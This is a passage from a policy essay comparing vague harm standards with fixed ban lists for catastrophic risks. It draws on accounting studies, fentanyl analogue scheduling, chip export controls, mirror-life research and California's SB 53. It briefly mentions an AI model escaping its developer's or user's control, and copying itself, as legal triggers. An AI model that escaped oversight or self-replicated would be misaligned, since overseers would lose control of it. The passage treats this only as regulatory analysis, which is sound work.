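Their most important result for catastrophes is that people are most likely to take too little care when the best level of risk, x\*, is close to zero. If harm rises in proportion to the chance of an accident, whether people take too little care depends on how wide the uncertainty is compared with x\*, and not on the size of the accident. Say the best level is a 1 in 100 million chance of disaster, but the enforcer might draw the line anywhere up to 1 in a million. A laboratory at the best level has a 1 percent chance of being over the line. If it takes twice the risk, that chance rises to only 2 percent, so it has little reason to be careful,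 however terrible the accident would be. Experts' estimates of very small probabilities can easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so this is a serious problem for the sample standard.

The laboratory could not pay for a disaster on that scale anyway. A more realistic penalty is a fixed one, such as closing the laboratory or sending its director to prison. The right fixed penalty is L′(x\*) divided by F′(x\*). If the range of possible lines doubles in width, F′ halves, and the penalty must double to produce the same care. Lawmakers can't keep doubling a prison sentence, so eventually they have to narrow the range instead.

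### What accountants do with vague standards

The model assumes that people calculate. Some of the best direct evidence on how professionals respond to precise and vague norms comes from accounting. American accounting rules long used exact thresholds to decide whether a company had to record a lease as debt. For example, a lease qualified if it lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life. International standards used general wording for the same idea and left more to judgment.

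*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions under a more precise or a less precise standard. Officers under the less precise standard agreed with one another more and were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flattered the company. Under the more precise standard, officers reported less aggressively when the company had a strong audit committee, the group of board members who oversee its accounts.

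The greater agreement without a threshold is surprising, since predictability is supposed to be the main advantage of a precise rule. A threshold may reduce agreement because some officers ask what the lease really amounts to, while others ask which side of the line they can get it on. Without a threshold, they all have to ask what the lease amounts to, and people with similar training may answer that similarly.

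Other studies give this result some support. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2019) finds that earlier evidence contradicts the common view that exact thresholds leave managers less room to manipulate their accounts. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. They varied both the standard and the type of auditor, and found that the two had a joint effect. Changing only the wording of a standard therefore does not reliably change behaviour.

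*Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* uses data from actual companies and finds that managers on average use the freedom of a general standard to describe their business more accurately. But some use it to inflate earnings, especially when the company is close to bankruptcy, about to issue shares or just short of a prominent target. A laboratory about to lose its funding, or a state losing an arms race, has similar reasons to interpret "unreasonable risk" in its own favor.

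Accountants also have advantages that people working near a catastrophic risk might lack. They share training and a professional culture, and they deal with thousands of similar leases. Korobkin argues that a standard which asks people to follow their community's norms may be easier to obey than a complicated rule. A manufacturer who must dispose of waste in a "reasonable" way might have to study health risks and local demographics, but one who must follow the practice of the trade can see what other manufacturers do. Laboratories that handle known pathogens have established practices of this kind, but the director of an experiment that nobody has tried before has no common practice to copy.

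### Keeping people away from the edge

Some uncertainty about where a line lies might still be useful when crossing it would be catastrophic. Kirn treated a clear limit as an invitation to drive right up to it, and a company could treat Annex A the same way. In the example above, the director who thinks the line lies between 7 and 13 chooses a risk of 7.3, which leaves a margin of safety that seems worth having if crossing the line could kill a million people.

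Lawmakers could get the same margin by drawing a clear line at 7.3. The director would obey it and would not need a lawyer to guess where it was. This works only if the lawmakers know roughly where the danger begins. When they don't, they may set the line far too high, and people will confidently go right up to it. A vague standard works better then, but only if the people it regulates know more about the danger than the lawmakers do and have something to lose.

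Extra caution discourages useful research as well as dangerous research. In the model, the laboratory receives the benefit B(x), so it loses as much as society does when it gives something up. Medical research doesn't work that way. Suppose the experiment with 2,000 expected deaths would also save 10,000 lives on average. Society would gain from it, but the director would receive little more than her salary if the treatment worked, and she might go to prison if the enforcer disagreed with her about what is "unreasonable". She will probably drop the project, and nobody will count the people it would have saved.

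A vague standard also deters cautious organizations more than risk-takers. A university with cautious lawyers will avoid experiments that might be illegal, while a company willing to take legal risks will not. If such companies run the more dangerous experiments, the standard stops the safer work and leaves enforcers to deal with the more dangerous work.

The effect of legal uncertainty depends partly on whether people need permission before they act. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that uncertainty makes people worse off when bigger violations bring heavier penalties or a greater chance of enforcement. Even if they adjust their behaviour well, they face a higher chance of trouble. Baker and Raskolnikov say this explains why large companies lobby for clear rules and accept less favourable ones to get them. But people who don't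 mind risk can gain from uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator approves. This is probably because such a regulator would usually refuse, so wider variation in its judgments gives applicants a better chance of approval, and they lose only the effort of applying if refused. A laboratory seeking approval would benefit, but the public might not, because some of those approvals will be mistakes.

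### A line that rivals can see

A clear law also lets outsiders see when someone has broken it. This matters most between states, because no court can reliably make a powerful one obey, and the others have to agree on a response themselves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or time. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. He called such answers focal points, choices that stand out so that each person expects the others to make them too. He thought enemies also use them to limit wars. Both sides can recognise "no poison gas" as a limit without discussing it, but a limit of "a little poison gas" would leave them arguing over how much and where.

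A joint response to a violation is like Eric Posner's example of choosing which side of the road to drive on, because each party does better by matching the others. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them and often fail unless enough states join. Suppose sanctions need six of eight states, and each state joins if its own expert panel concludes that a rival has broken the law. If each panel has a 90 percent chance of finding a violation, at least six will do so about 96 percent of the time. If the chance falls to 70 percent, because the law forbids "unreasonable risk" and the rival has a plausible defence, at least six will do so only about 55 percent of the time. These figures assume that the panels judge independently. The problem may be worse in practice, since a government that doubts the others will join has a reason to hold back even if its own experts are sure.

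The benefit depends on whether others can detect a violation. Seismometers pick up any militarily significant nuclear explosion, so item (1) of the sample list gives states a good focal point. Item (2) is defined just as clearly, but outsiders cannot detect a virus in a freezer. States would first have to agree on inspections, and the clear definition would only help inspectors identify what they find.

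Even a visible breach doesn't guarantee a response. In 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Western governments largely agreed that the line had been crossed, but the British parliament voted against military action. The United States then accepted a Russian-backed deal for Syria to give up its declared stockpile, and did not carry out the strike it had threatened.

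## How a fixed list leaves gaps and how people move into them

People can tell from a fixed list what is allowed as well as what is banned. A laboratory director who reads Annex A of the sample list learns which pathogens she may not keep and, by elimination, that she may keep every other one. Some of the unlisted pathogens will be dangerous too. Nobody may have thought of the danger when lawmakers wrote the annex, or lawmakers may have known about it and left those pathogens off. People may also have developed new ones precisely because the annex did not cover them.

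### A danger that no list named

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create a mirror organism, which some of them had once hoped to do. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

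Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the authors thought it would take at least another decade. Their analysis suggests that immune systems would largely fail to stop one, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly not attack it. They could not rule out fatal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. A few people had raised the danger before, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly, and most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first.

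Governments' lists of dangerous agents at the time did not mention mirror organisms, probably because lawmakers seldom ban things that don't exist. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons defines them by their purpose, so it would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon. But the treaty permits peaceful work, and the scientists who wanted to build a mirror bacterium were curious or hoped to use it to manufacture medicines.

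The sample standard would probably not have stopped them either. An enforcer who wanted to know in 2023 whether the work created an unreasonable risk would have asked the leading experts, some of whom were doing the work themselves. The two forms differ more after the warning, because an enforcer applying the standard could act as soon as it accepted the new analysis, while one applying the list would have to wait for a new entry.

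The wait has lasted almost two years so far, and scientists have moved faster than governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the analysis and supported its key findings. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life, and that as far as they knew all work with that goal had stopped.

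No government had turned this agreement into law by the summer of 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* took predictions until July on whether mirror materials would be added to an international export control list or certain national lists by the end of 2032, which implies they were not already listed. At the end of that month, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy response. In October, RBC-Ukraine's news article *Дзеркальне життя* ("Mirror Life") reported that US government documents now mention "mirror organisms" and that the White House may be preparing limits on dangerous biological research. The article does not quote the provision, so it is unclear whether the mention would bind anyone.

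Lawmakers can often wait to add a danger to the list until it has done some harm. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that this approach fails for mirror organisms, because the knowledge needed to copy one could spread quickly once somebody had made the first. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a RAND report, there would also be few reliable early warning signs.

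A ban on mirror organisms is hard to word. "No one may create a mirror organism" is clear, but it would allow every step up to the last one. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good drugs, so nobody wants to ban them all. Adamala and colleagues therefore proposed banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and preventing the production of certain complete sets of components. In Think Global Health, two of them conceded that it is unclear what the rules on components should be or how to enforce them.

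### Known dangers that stay off the list

The US government's rules on risky biology have also had gaps. In March 2012 it adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that someone could easily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered a project only if it involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and might produce one of seven named effects. Officials could check both conditions quickly.

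The list of 15 did not include the coronavirus that causes SARS. That virus had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and killed nearly 800 people, so the officials who drew up the list knew about it. In October 2014 the same government made a separate decision to pause new funding for certain experiments on the SARS virus, the related MERS virus and influenza. When the government lifted the pause in 2017, the health department adopted a framework that described the pathogens of concern by how easily they might spread and how severe a disease they might cause, without naming any. The framework applied only to research that the department might fund.

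In May 2024 the White House merged these strands into one policy, which replaced the 15 agents with a much longer list and added a category for research that might produce a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. The policy therefore combined a fixed list with something closer to a standard. It still fitted mirror bacteria badly, because the added category concerned experiments that make an existing pathogen more dangerous, and a mirror bacterium might come from a harmless species.

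The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that restricted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order defined that research partly by its possible consequences for society and partly by a list of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. If the documents that RBC-Ukraine described in October 2026 are that replacement, they are more than a year late.

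The government took 12 years to get from 15 agents to the longer list, only partly because of the science. Every new entry obliges universities to review more projects, most of them harmless, and researchers complain. Formal procedures add further delay, as with the Novichok nerve agents, which the chemical weapons treaty did not list until 2019. All these US policies also worked mainly through federal funding, so a privately financed laboratory could fall outside them whatever organism it used.

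Officials might also leave a danger off a public list to avoid advertising it. RAND's strategists reject that reasoning for mirror life. They think secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills exist around the world, and that attempted secrecy would make rival states suspect one another.

The sample standard has an advantage with known dangers, because an enforcer could not excuse inaction on the grounds that SARS was not on a list. The advantage is smaller if the same people would write the list and apply the standard. Officials who thought it too burdensome to review SARS research could have left SARS off the list in 2012, and under a standard they could have called the same research reasonable.

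### How a rare case becomes a common one

Lawmakers also have a good reason to leave some things off the list. Kaplow's model implies that an entry for rare conduct costs more to write than it saves. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), Weisbach found a flaw in applying this reasoning to taxation.

A tax rule has to rely on features that are easy to check, such as the length of a contract or the name of a security. Lawmakers choose those features with common transactions in mind, and the rule will usually tax those correctly, but it will tax some unusual transactions too heavily and others too lightly. If the unusual transactions stayed rare, lawmakers could ignore them with little harm, as Kaplow's model suggests.

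Weisbach argues that a tax rule itself affects how often people use unusual transactions. When the rule taxes one too lightly, advisers sell it to their clients until it becomes common, and when the rule taxes one too heavily, people avoid it. The mistakes that cost the government money therefore multiply, while the opposite mistakes fade away. Lawmakers respond with a second rule for the transaction that has become popular, but that rule has its own unusual cases, and the process starts again. This is one reason tax codes grow so long.

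A standard that taxes each transaction according to its real economic effect gives people no reason to arrange transactions in odd ways. Unusual transactions stay rare, so the law can safely leave them out. Weisbach concluded that standards can be simpler than rules in tax law, although lawyers usually assume the reverse.

A similar process could affect Annex A. Suppose 1,000 laboratories work with listed pathogens, while two work with an unlisted relative that is just as dangerous. On Kaplow's reasoning, an entry that affects two laboratories isn't worth the research. Once the list comes into force, the relative is the only organism of its type that anyone may legally keep. If a tenth of the 1,000 laboratories switch to it, 102 laboratories will be using it, and the missing entry will be one of the most important the annex could include. Switching from a banned activity to an unlisted one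 that serves the same end is called substitution.

Taxpayers can move into the gaps in a fixed list more easily than laboratories. They often only have to rewrite some documents, and they gain money at once, while a research team that changes its organism may lose years of work. Most teams also want a scientific result and don't want to handle anything dangerous, so some would switch to a safer organism, which is the purpose of the law.

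Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe doesn't care whether the law permits his plan, only whether anyone will stop him. An enforcer whose mandate is limited to a list of pathogens would have no power to act against him if he used an unlisted one, even if it knew exactly what he was planning. He would therefore have reason to study the list closely for omissions.

### Four ways to ban a drug

Drug laws offer the best measurements of substitution, because governments have tried several forms of ban and forensic laboratories count what the police seize. Drug seizures have nothing to do with global catastrophe, but the figures show how quickly determined people respond to the wording of a law.

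American drug law starts from a list of drugs, which the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain. Chemists can alter it to make a related drug, known as an analogue, that no schedule names. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the US government's auditor, the GAO, describes what followed.

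The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) at first listed each analogue separately. Even an emergency order typically took more than a year, and new ones appeared in the meantime. DEA identified 26 new analogues from 2016 to January 2018. When it reviewed 17 of these, it collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths, from only a limited number of places.

The government already had a clause for unlisted drugs. A 1986 law lets prosecutors treat a drug as if it were in Schedule I when its makers intend people to consume it and both its chemical structure and its effect are "substantially similar" to those of a drug in Schedule I or II. Prosecutors have to prove the similarity again in every trial, where each side can call its own experts and the jury chooses between them. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that one substance, unrelated to fentanyl, counted as an analogue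 in two prosecutions but not in a third. When a case also involved a listed drug, some prosecutors relied on that drug instead of the clause. In the 2019 fiscal year, at least 143 of 194 fentanyl analogue cases also involved a Schedule I drug.

The clause was in force throughout 2016 and 2017, when the 26 analogues were appearing, so it didn't deter everyone. The reason may be its procedure more than its breadth. A trafficker who knew about the clause could expect prosecutors to hesitate to use it.

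In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put a whole class of drugs into Schedule I. The class included any unlisted substance related to fentanyl by one or more of five specified changes to its structure. It covered perhaps thousands of substances, many of which nobody had ever made. The class ban was still a rule, since a chemist could apply it without considering what a substance did to people. Congress made it permanent in July 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025).

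Police reports of analogues not named in any schedule fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. GAO, with good reason, did not credit the ban with the drop.

Shortly before the order, DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, so they no longer counted as unlisted. The police encountered those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including them raises the total to 5,852 reports and shrinks the drop to about 17 percent. China, then a major source, also banned the class in May 2019. Prices, police priorities and better detection could have affected the numbers as well.

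The evidence that the ban discouraged people from inventing new analogues is better. DEA identified 12 new analogues in the two and a half years after the order and 26 in the two years or so before it. One of the earlier analogues, acryl fentanyl, had produced 2,149 police reports, more than four times as many as all 12 later ones combined.

The drug trade did not shrink. Reports of fentanyl analogues and related compounds, whether listed or not, rose from 28,464 in 2016 and 2017 to 43,967 in the next two years. Federal health data for 2018 showed deaths involving analogues falling and deaths involving fentanyl itself rising. American customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in the 2018 fiscal year and only 10 in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Traffickers seem to have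 returned to fentanyl, which was already illegal, once its analogues had lost their legal advantage.

Nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids outside the class, spread in the United States from about 2019, and DEA went back to listing them one at a time. Dealers also mixed fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary sedative that was not on the federal schedules, and in 2023 the White House declared the mixture an emerging threat. The class ban may have had little to do with the mixing, since xylazine had been common in Puerto Rico's drug supply for years.

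Fentanyl analogues haven't disappeared either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, federal courts sentenced 126 people for trafficking them in 2019 and 348 in 2024. Sentences for trafficking fentanyl itself grew faster, from 895 to 3,639, so the analogues' share of the combined total fell from about 12 percent to 9 percent.

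A class ban also covers harmless substances. Some chemical relatives of fentanyl may have no effect, and others might make useful medicines. Naloxone, for example, resembles dangerous drugs but reverses opioid overdoses. Health officials were not sure they could evaluate the class, because it includes substances that nobody has identified. DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study these substances, but research organisations told GAO that permission to work on any Schedule I drug can take more than a year. Scientists who suspect a substance is harmless need that permission to gather the evidence that would get it off the list.

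Britain tried a broader ban with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. It forbids people to produce or supply any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless the substance is on a fixed list of exemptions, which includes alcohol and medicines. One of the Act's aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which chemists altered a drug each time the government banned one.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had largely ended the open sale of new psychoactive substances. The police identified 332 shops that stopped selling them. Prices seem to have risen, and use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. But street dealers became the main source, use stayed high among homeless people and prisoners, and there was some evidence that vulnerable users went back to older drugs. Deaths linked to the new substances fell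 in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. The reviewers warned that they could not prove what the Act had caused, because it covered the whole country at once, leaving no region for comparison.

A small number of samples suggested that new substances also kept appearing. The reviewers offered two explanations. An older drug law carried heavier penalties than the 2016 Act, so chemists could still gain by keeping a drug off the older law's list. The market is also global, so chemists may have been designing drugs to evade other countries' lists. If so, one country's broad ban did little to stop invention while narrower lists remained elsewhere.

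| Form of ban | What happened | Where people went |
|---|---|---|
| One drug at a time | 26 new fentanyl analogues in about two years | To the next unlisted analogue |
| A clause covering "substantially similar" drugs | In force during the same surge, but slow and unpredictable in court | To the next unlisted analogue |
| A whole chemical class | Fewer new analogues | Largely to fentanyl itself |
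| Everything psychoactive, with exemptions | Open sale ended and adult use fell | To street dealers, and perhaps to older drugs |

These outcomes come from different markets and countries, so the table can't rank the four forms. It shows that the broader bans reduced the incentive to invent unlisted drugs, and that traffickers then broke the law openly, which drug police cannot prevent. An enforcer like Bostrom's, which could reliably stop everything on its list, would have to worry only about unlisted routes, so its closest parallel is the American experience before 2018.

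### Chips built to fit a threshold

A legitimate company can do the same thing without breaking any law. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China. The main test covered chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold for how quickly they exchanged data with other chips.

Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially its existing A100 with slower connections. It later adapted its stronger H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. In October 2023 the government replaced the connection test with tests of computing power, which brought both chips under the ban. By then, Chinese companies had legally bought both. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train a model. The model, released in December 2024, compared well with leading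 American ones.

Lawmakers had included the connection speed because it matters when thousands of chips work together. Leaving it out, as they did a year later, would have stopped sales of more chips with harmless uses. Whenever a ban covers only products that have two particular features, a designer can avoid it by removing the less important one.

### How much risk a list leaves behind

An example with invented figures shows why substitution matters. Suppose the world faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. A ban list covers the activities that account for 90 percent of that risk, and the enforcer stops all of them.

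If nobody switches, the unlisted activities leave a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Now suppose half of the blocked risk moves to unlisted routes that are just as dangerous. That brings back 0.45 percent, for a total of 0.55 percent a year. In general, the remaining risk is

r × (1 − c + cs)

where r is the yearly risk without a list, c is the share that the list covers and s is the share of the blocked risk that moves elsewhere.

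| Illustrative case | Risk each year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 1% | 63% |
| List covers 90%, half switches | 0.55% | 42% |
| List covers 99%, half switches | 0.505% | 40% |
| List covers 90%, a quarter switches | 0.325% | 28% |
| List covers 90%, nobody switches | 0.1% | 10% |

If half the blocked risk moves to activities that aren't on the list, a list covering 90 percent of the yearly risk removes only 45 percent of it. Extending coverage to 99 percent raises that to only 49.5 percent, while cutting the share that moves from a half to a quarter raises it to 67.5 percent. Adding an entry can also reduce that share if it bans an attractive alternative, so the entries worth adding are the ones people would otherwise turn to, even if hardly anyone uses them yet. Weisbach's argument about lost tax applies here to deaths.

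Nobody knows the real value of s, and it will vary from one danger to another. It might be close to zero for nuclear explosives, because every design needs material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Such material is very hard to make, so controls on it affect all the designs at once. The value could be high for engineered pathogens, which have many possible starting points. Switching can also lead to something worse, as when an attacker who cannot get a listed pathogen turns to one for which no vaccine exists.

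### Slower and more expensive alternatives

Defenders of ban lists can reasonably reply that people generally choose the easiest route first and lawmakers usually list the easiest routes first, so those who switch are left with something harder. The alternatives are then more expensive, slower and more likely to fail. Adamala and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they proposed that anyone trying to make mirror bacteria should face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. In Think Global Health, the two authors described the aim as keeping the necessary resources out of reach of most actors.

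In the arithmetic above, an unlisted route is as dangerous as a listed one. If people who switch are a fifth as likely to succeed, switching adds back a risk of 0.09 percent a year instead of 0.45 percent. The total risk is then 0.19 percent a year, or about 17 percent over a century. The list would remove more than four-fifths of the yearly risk, even if half of the people it stopped kept trying.

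British drug prices rose after 2016, and the redesigned chips were somewhat worse than the originals for large projects, both of which fit this reply. The fentanyl analogues fit it less well, because chemists produced new ones about as fast as the DEA could name them, and some were far more potent than fentanyl.

The benefit of a ban depends heavily on whether unlisted routes stay harder than the banned ones. The first person to develop an unlisted route has to do the research, but others can copy it easily if the method gets out. Suppose the ban delays all switching by ten years, after which the alternatives are as easy as the banned routes were. The risk is then 0.1 percent a year for a decade and 0.55 percent a year afterwards. Over a century, that adds up to about 40 percent, only slightly below the 42 percent with no delay.

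The delay reduces the risk far more if lawmakers close each gap soon after people find it. If people need ten years to find each gap and lawmakers close it two years later, the world faces the higher risk for only two years in every twelve. The risk over the century then falls to about 16 percent, provided that lawmakers notice each new route before somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe.

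## Applying a general harm standard before the harm happens

Under a general harm standard, people gain nothing by switching from one dangerous activity to another, because the standard covers both. But the standard is hard to apply, because an enforcer can prevent a catastrophe only by acting beforehand, when no one has died and often nothing similar has ever happened.

### Bans defined by their outcome

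Campaigners have proposed an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) objected that a ban based on that definition could take effect only after the damage, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. She wants lawmakers to ban precursors instead, meaning the quantities or capabilities that make the disaster possible. She models this on nuclear and missile controls, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Her illustrative thresholds for AI include the ability to copy itself without help.

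The objection is correct about a law that forbids causing extinction, since no one breaks that law until the harm happens. A law against building something that could cause extinction can be enforced before anyone dies, because the danger already exists. Police stop drunk drivers on the same basis. The sample standard likewise forbids creating a risk, which a laboratory can do without anyone falling ill.

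One of Hernandez's own examples shows that a law can apply before harm happens without setting a precise threshold. She points out that European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in. The law requires "appropriate" security measures, which is a standard.

Hernandez's argument about vagueness is harder to answer. She writes that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about extinction. She also expects companies that face only fines to get around a vague ban, much as multinationals legally avoid perhaps 80 percent of what tax law is meant to achieve. But tax avoidance is a poor example for her case because detailed rules make it easier, as Weisbach argued. A reader of her post who works in Tokyo replied that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous, publishes non-binding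 answers to companies' questions, and penalises firms that break the spirit of the law. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that an active regulator can make a vague law hard to exploit.

### What the enforcer has to decide

The sample standard is a single sentence, but an enforcer applying it to a laboratory has to decide how large the harm could be, how likely it is, who would cause it, what evidence to accept and who has to prove the case.

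The figure of a million deaths leaves open which deaths to count together. Air pollution kills several million people a year, although no single power station kills that many. If the enforcer adds everyone's emissions together, the standard covers electricity generation. If it counts only sudden events, it may miss a virus that takes thirty years to kill its victims.

Causes are just as hard to separate. Suppose a team publishes a way to make a virus more contagious, a student elsewhere copies the method, and a thief steals the student's samples and releases them. If only the thief "created" the risk, the enforcer has just the few hours between the theft and the release to find him. If all three did, the standard also covers the journal that published the article and perhaps the company that sold the equipment.

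For car accidents, an enforcer can consult decades of records. For an engineered virus, the enforcer has animal experiments, computer models, near misses at other laboratories and the opinions of experts who disagree. Suppose the experts' honest estimates of the risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and the enforcer treats anything above 1 in 10,000 as unreasonable. On the same evidence, the experiment goes ahead if the enforcer has to prove that the risk is above the limit, and stops if the director has to prove that it is below. The burden of proof in effect decides the outcome, and the sample standard doesn't say who bears it.

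### Definitions in two American laws

Legislators writing laws on catastrophic risk from AI have faced the same questions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to the developers of the largest AI models. The table uses the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Question | Answer in SB 53 | Number or judgment |
|---|---|---|
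| How large a harm? | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Number |
| How likely? | "Foreseeable and material" | Judgment |
| Caused by whom? | A developer whose model will "materially contribute" to the harm | Judgment |
| Through what conduct? | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escape from its developer's or user's control | A fixed list, with judgment inside each entry |
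| Shown by what evidence? | The developer's assessment, using thresholds that it defines itself | Judgment |

Under California's SB 53, a harm counts only if it is both large enough and the result of conduct the act lists. The definition is easy to misread, and a summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these two requirements as alternatives. The act also excludes some risks, such as those from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form.

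The numbers were easy to change while the bill was in the legislature. The threshold was 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis and 50 in a later Assembly analysis. The words "foreseeable and material" stayed the same, and legislators could halve the death toll in the threshold without deciding whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is material.

The legislators were more precise about whom the act covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. State officials must review these definitions every year, considering whether a company can tell in advance that the act covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. Those are the advantages of a rule, and the legislators did not require the same review of "material".

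SB 53 can leave the word "material" vague because it doesn't forbid creating a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish their safety plans, assess the risks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A company that misjudges what is "material" may leave something out of a document, but under the sample standard, whether it could build the model at all would depend on the same judgment.

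The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to the sample standard. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum considered the bill's liability standard narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Lawyers often read that phrase loosely, to mean something a sensible person would have foreseen. Read literally, it would exclude nearly every catastrophe worth preventing, since a disaster with a 5 percent chance isn't probable.

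New York then reworked the RAISE Act to follow California's disclosure and reporting approach more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### When a risk is unreasonable

American courts have one well-known way to give "unreasonable" a meaning. In a 1947 case about a barge left without an attendant, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is unreasonable if

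B < P × L

To apply this Hand formula to a dangerous project, an enforcer can treat the benefit people lose by giving up the project as the burden. Suppose that benefit is $1 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the project is unlawful if its chance of killing a million people is above 1 in 10,000. If it could instead kill all eight billion people alive, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the limit falls to 1 in 80 million.

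| Benefit lost by stopping | Highest lawful chance of a million deaths | Highest lawful chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 80,000 |

The bottom row would trouble most people because it allows a company to take a 9 percent chance of killing a million people if the project is valuable enough. An enforcer could prevent this with an absolute cap on the risk, but the cap would be a rule.

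The top row covers a vast amount of ordinary research, such as work on new crops, microbes and drugs. Most of this work is surely harmless, but the enforcer needs a reason to believe that each project has less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone, and a general belief that such work is safe isn't precise enough. Reviewing every project would also cost far more than anyone would pay. The standard therefore formally applies to almost everything, but in practice the enforcer chooses which projects to worry about.

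Nobody can check the estimates either. To be 95 percent confident from experience that an activity's chance of disaster is below 1 in 80 million, you would need about 240 million trials without a disaster. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, you would still need about 30,000. Safety claims about new activities therefore rest on theory, and theories can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) works out how this affects risk estimates. Suppose a scientific paper puts the risk of an experiment at 1 in a billion, but one such paper in 1,000 contains a fatal mistake, and the risk in those cases is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the paper's figure and well above the limit of 1 in 80 million. Most of the danger comes from the chance that the paper is wrong, which cannot be calculated from the paper alone.

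The laboratory director's experiment, at its 1 in 10,000 risk, has an expected cost of $20 billion. The 10,000 lives it would save on average are worth $100 billion, so it is lawful under the formula. It would still be lawful at a risk of 1 in 2,500, but not at 1 in 1,500. An enforcer cannot distinguish those two risks by relying on experts who disagree by a factor of 10,000.

An enforcer might ignore the smallest risks. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Ignoring such risks would free most ordinary research from the standard, but it could also exclude some of the worst risks, since a 1 in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average.

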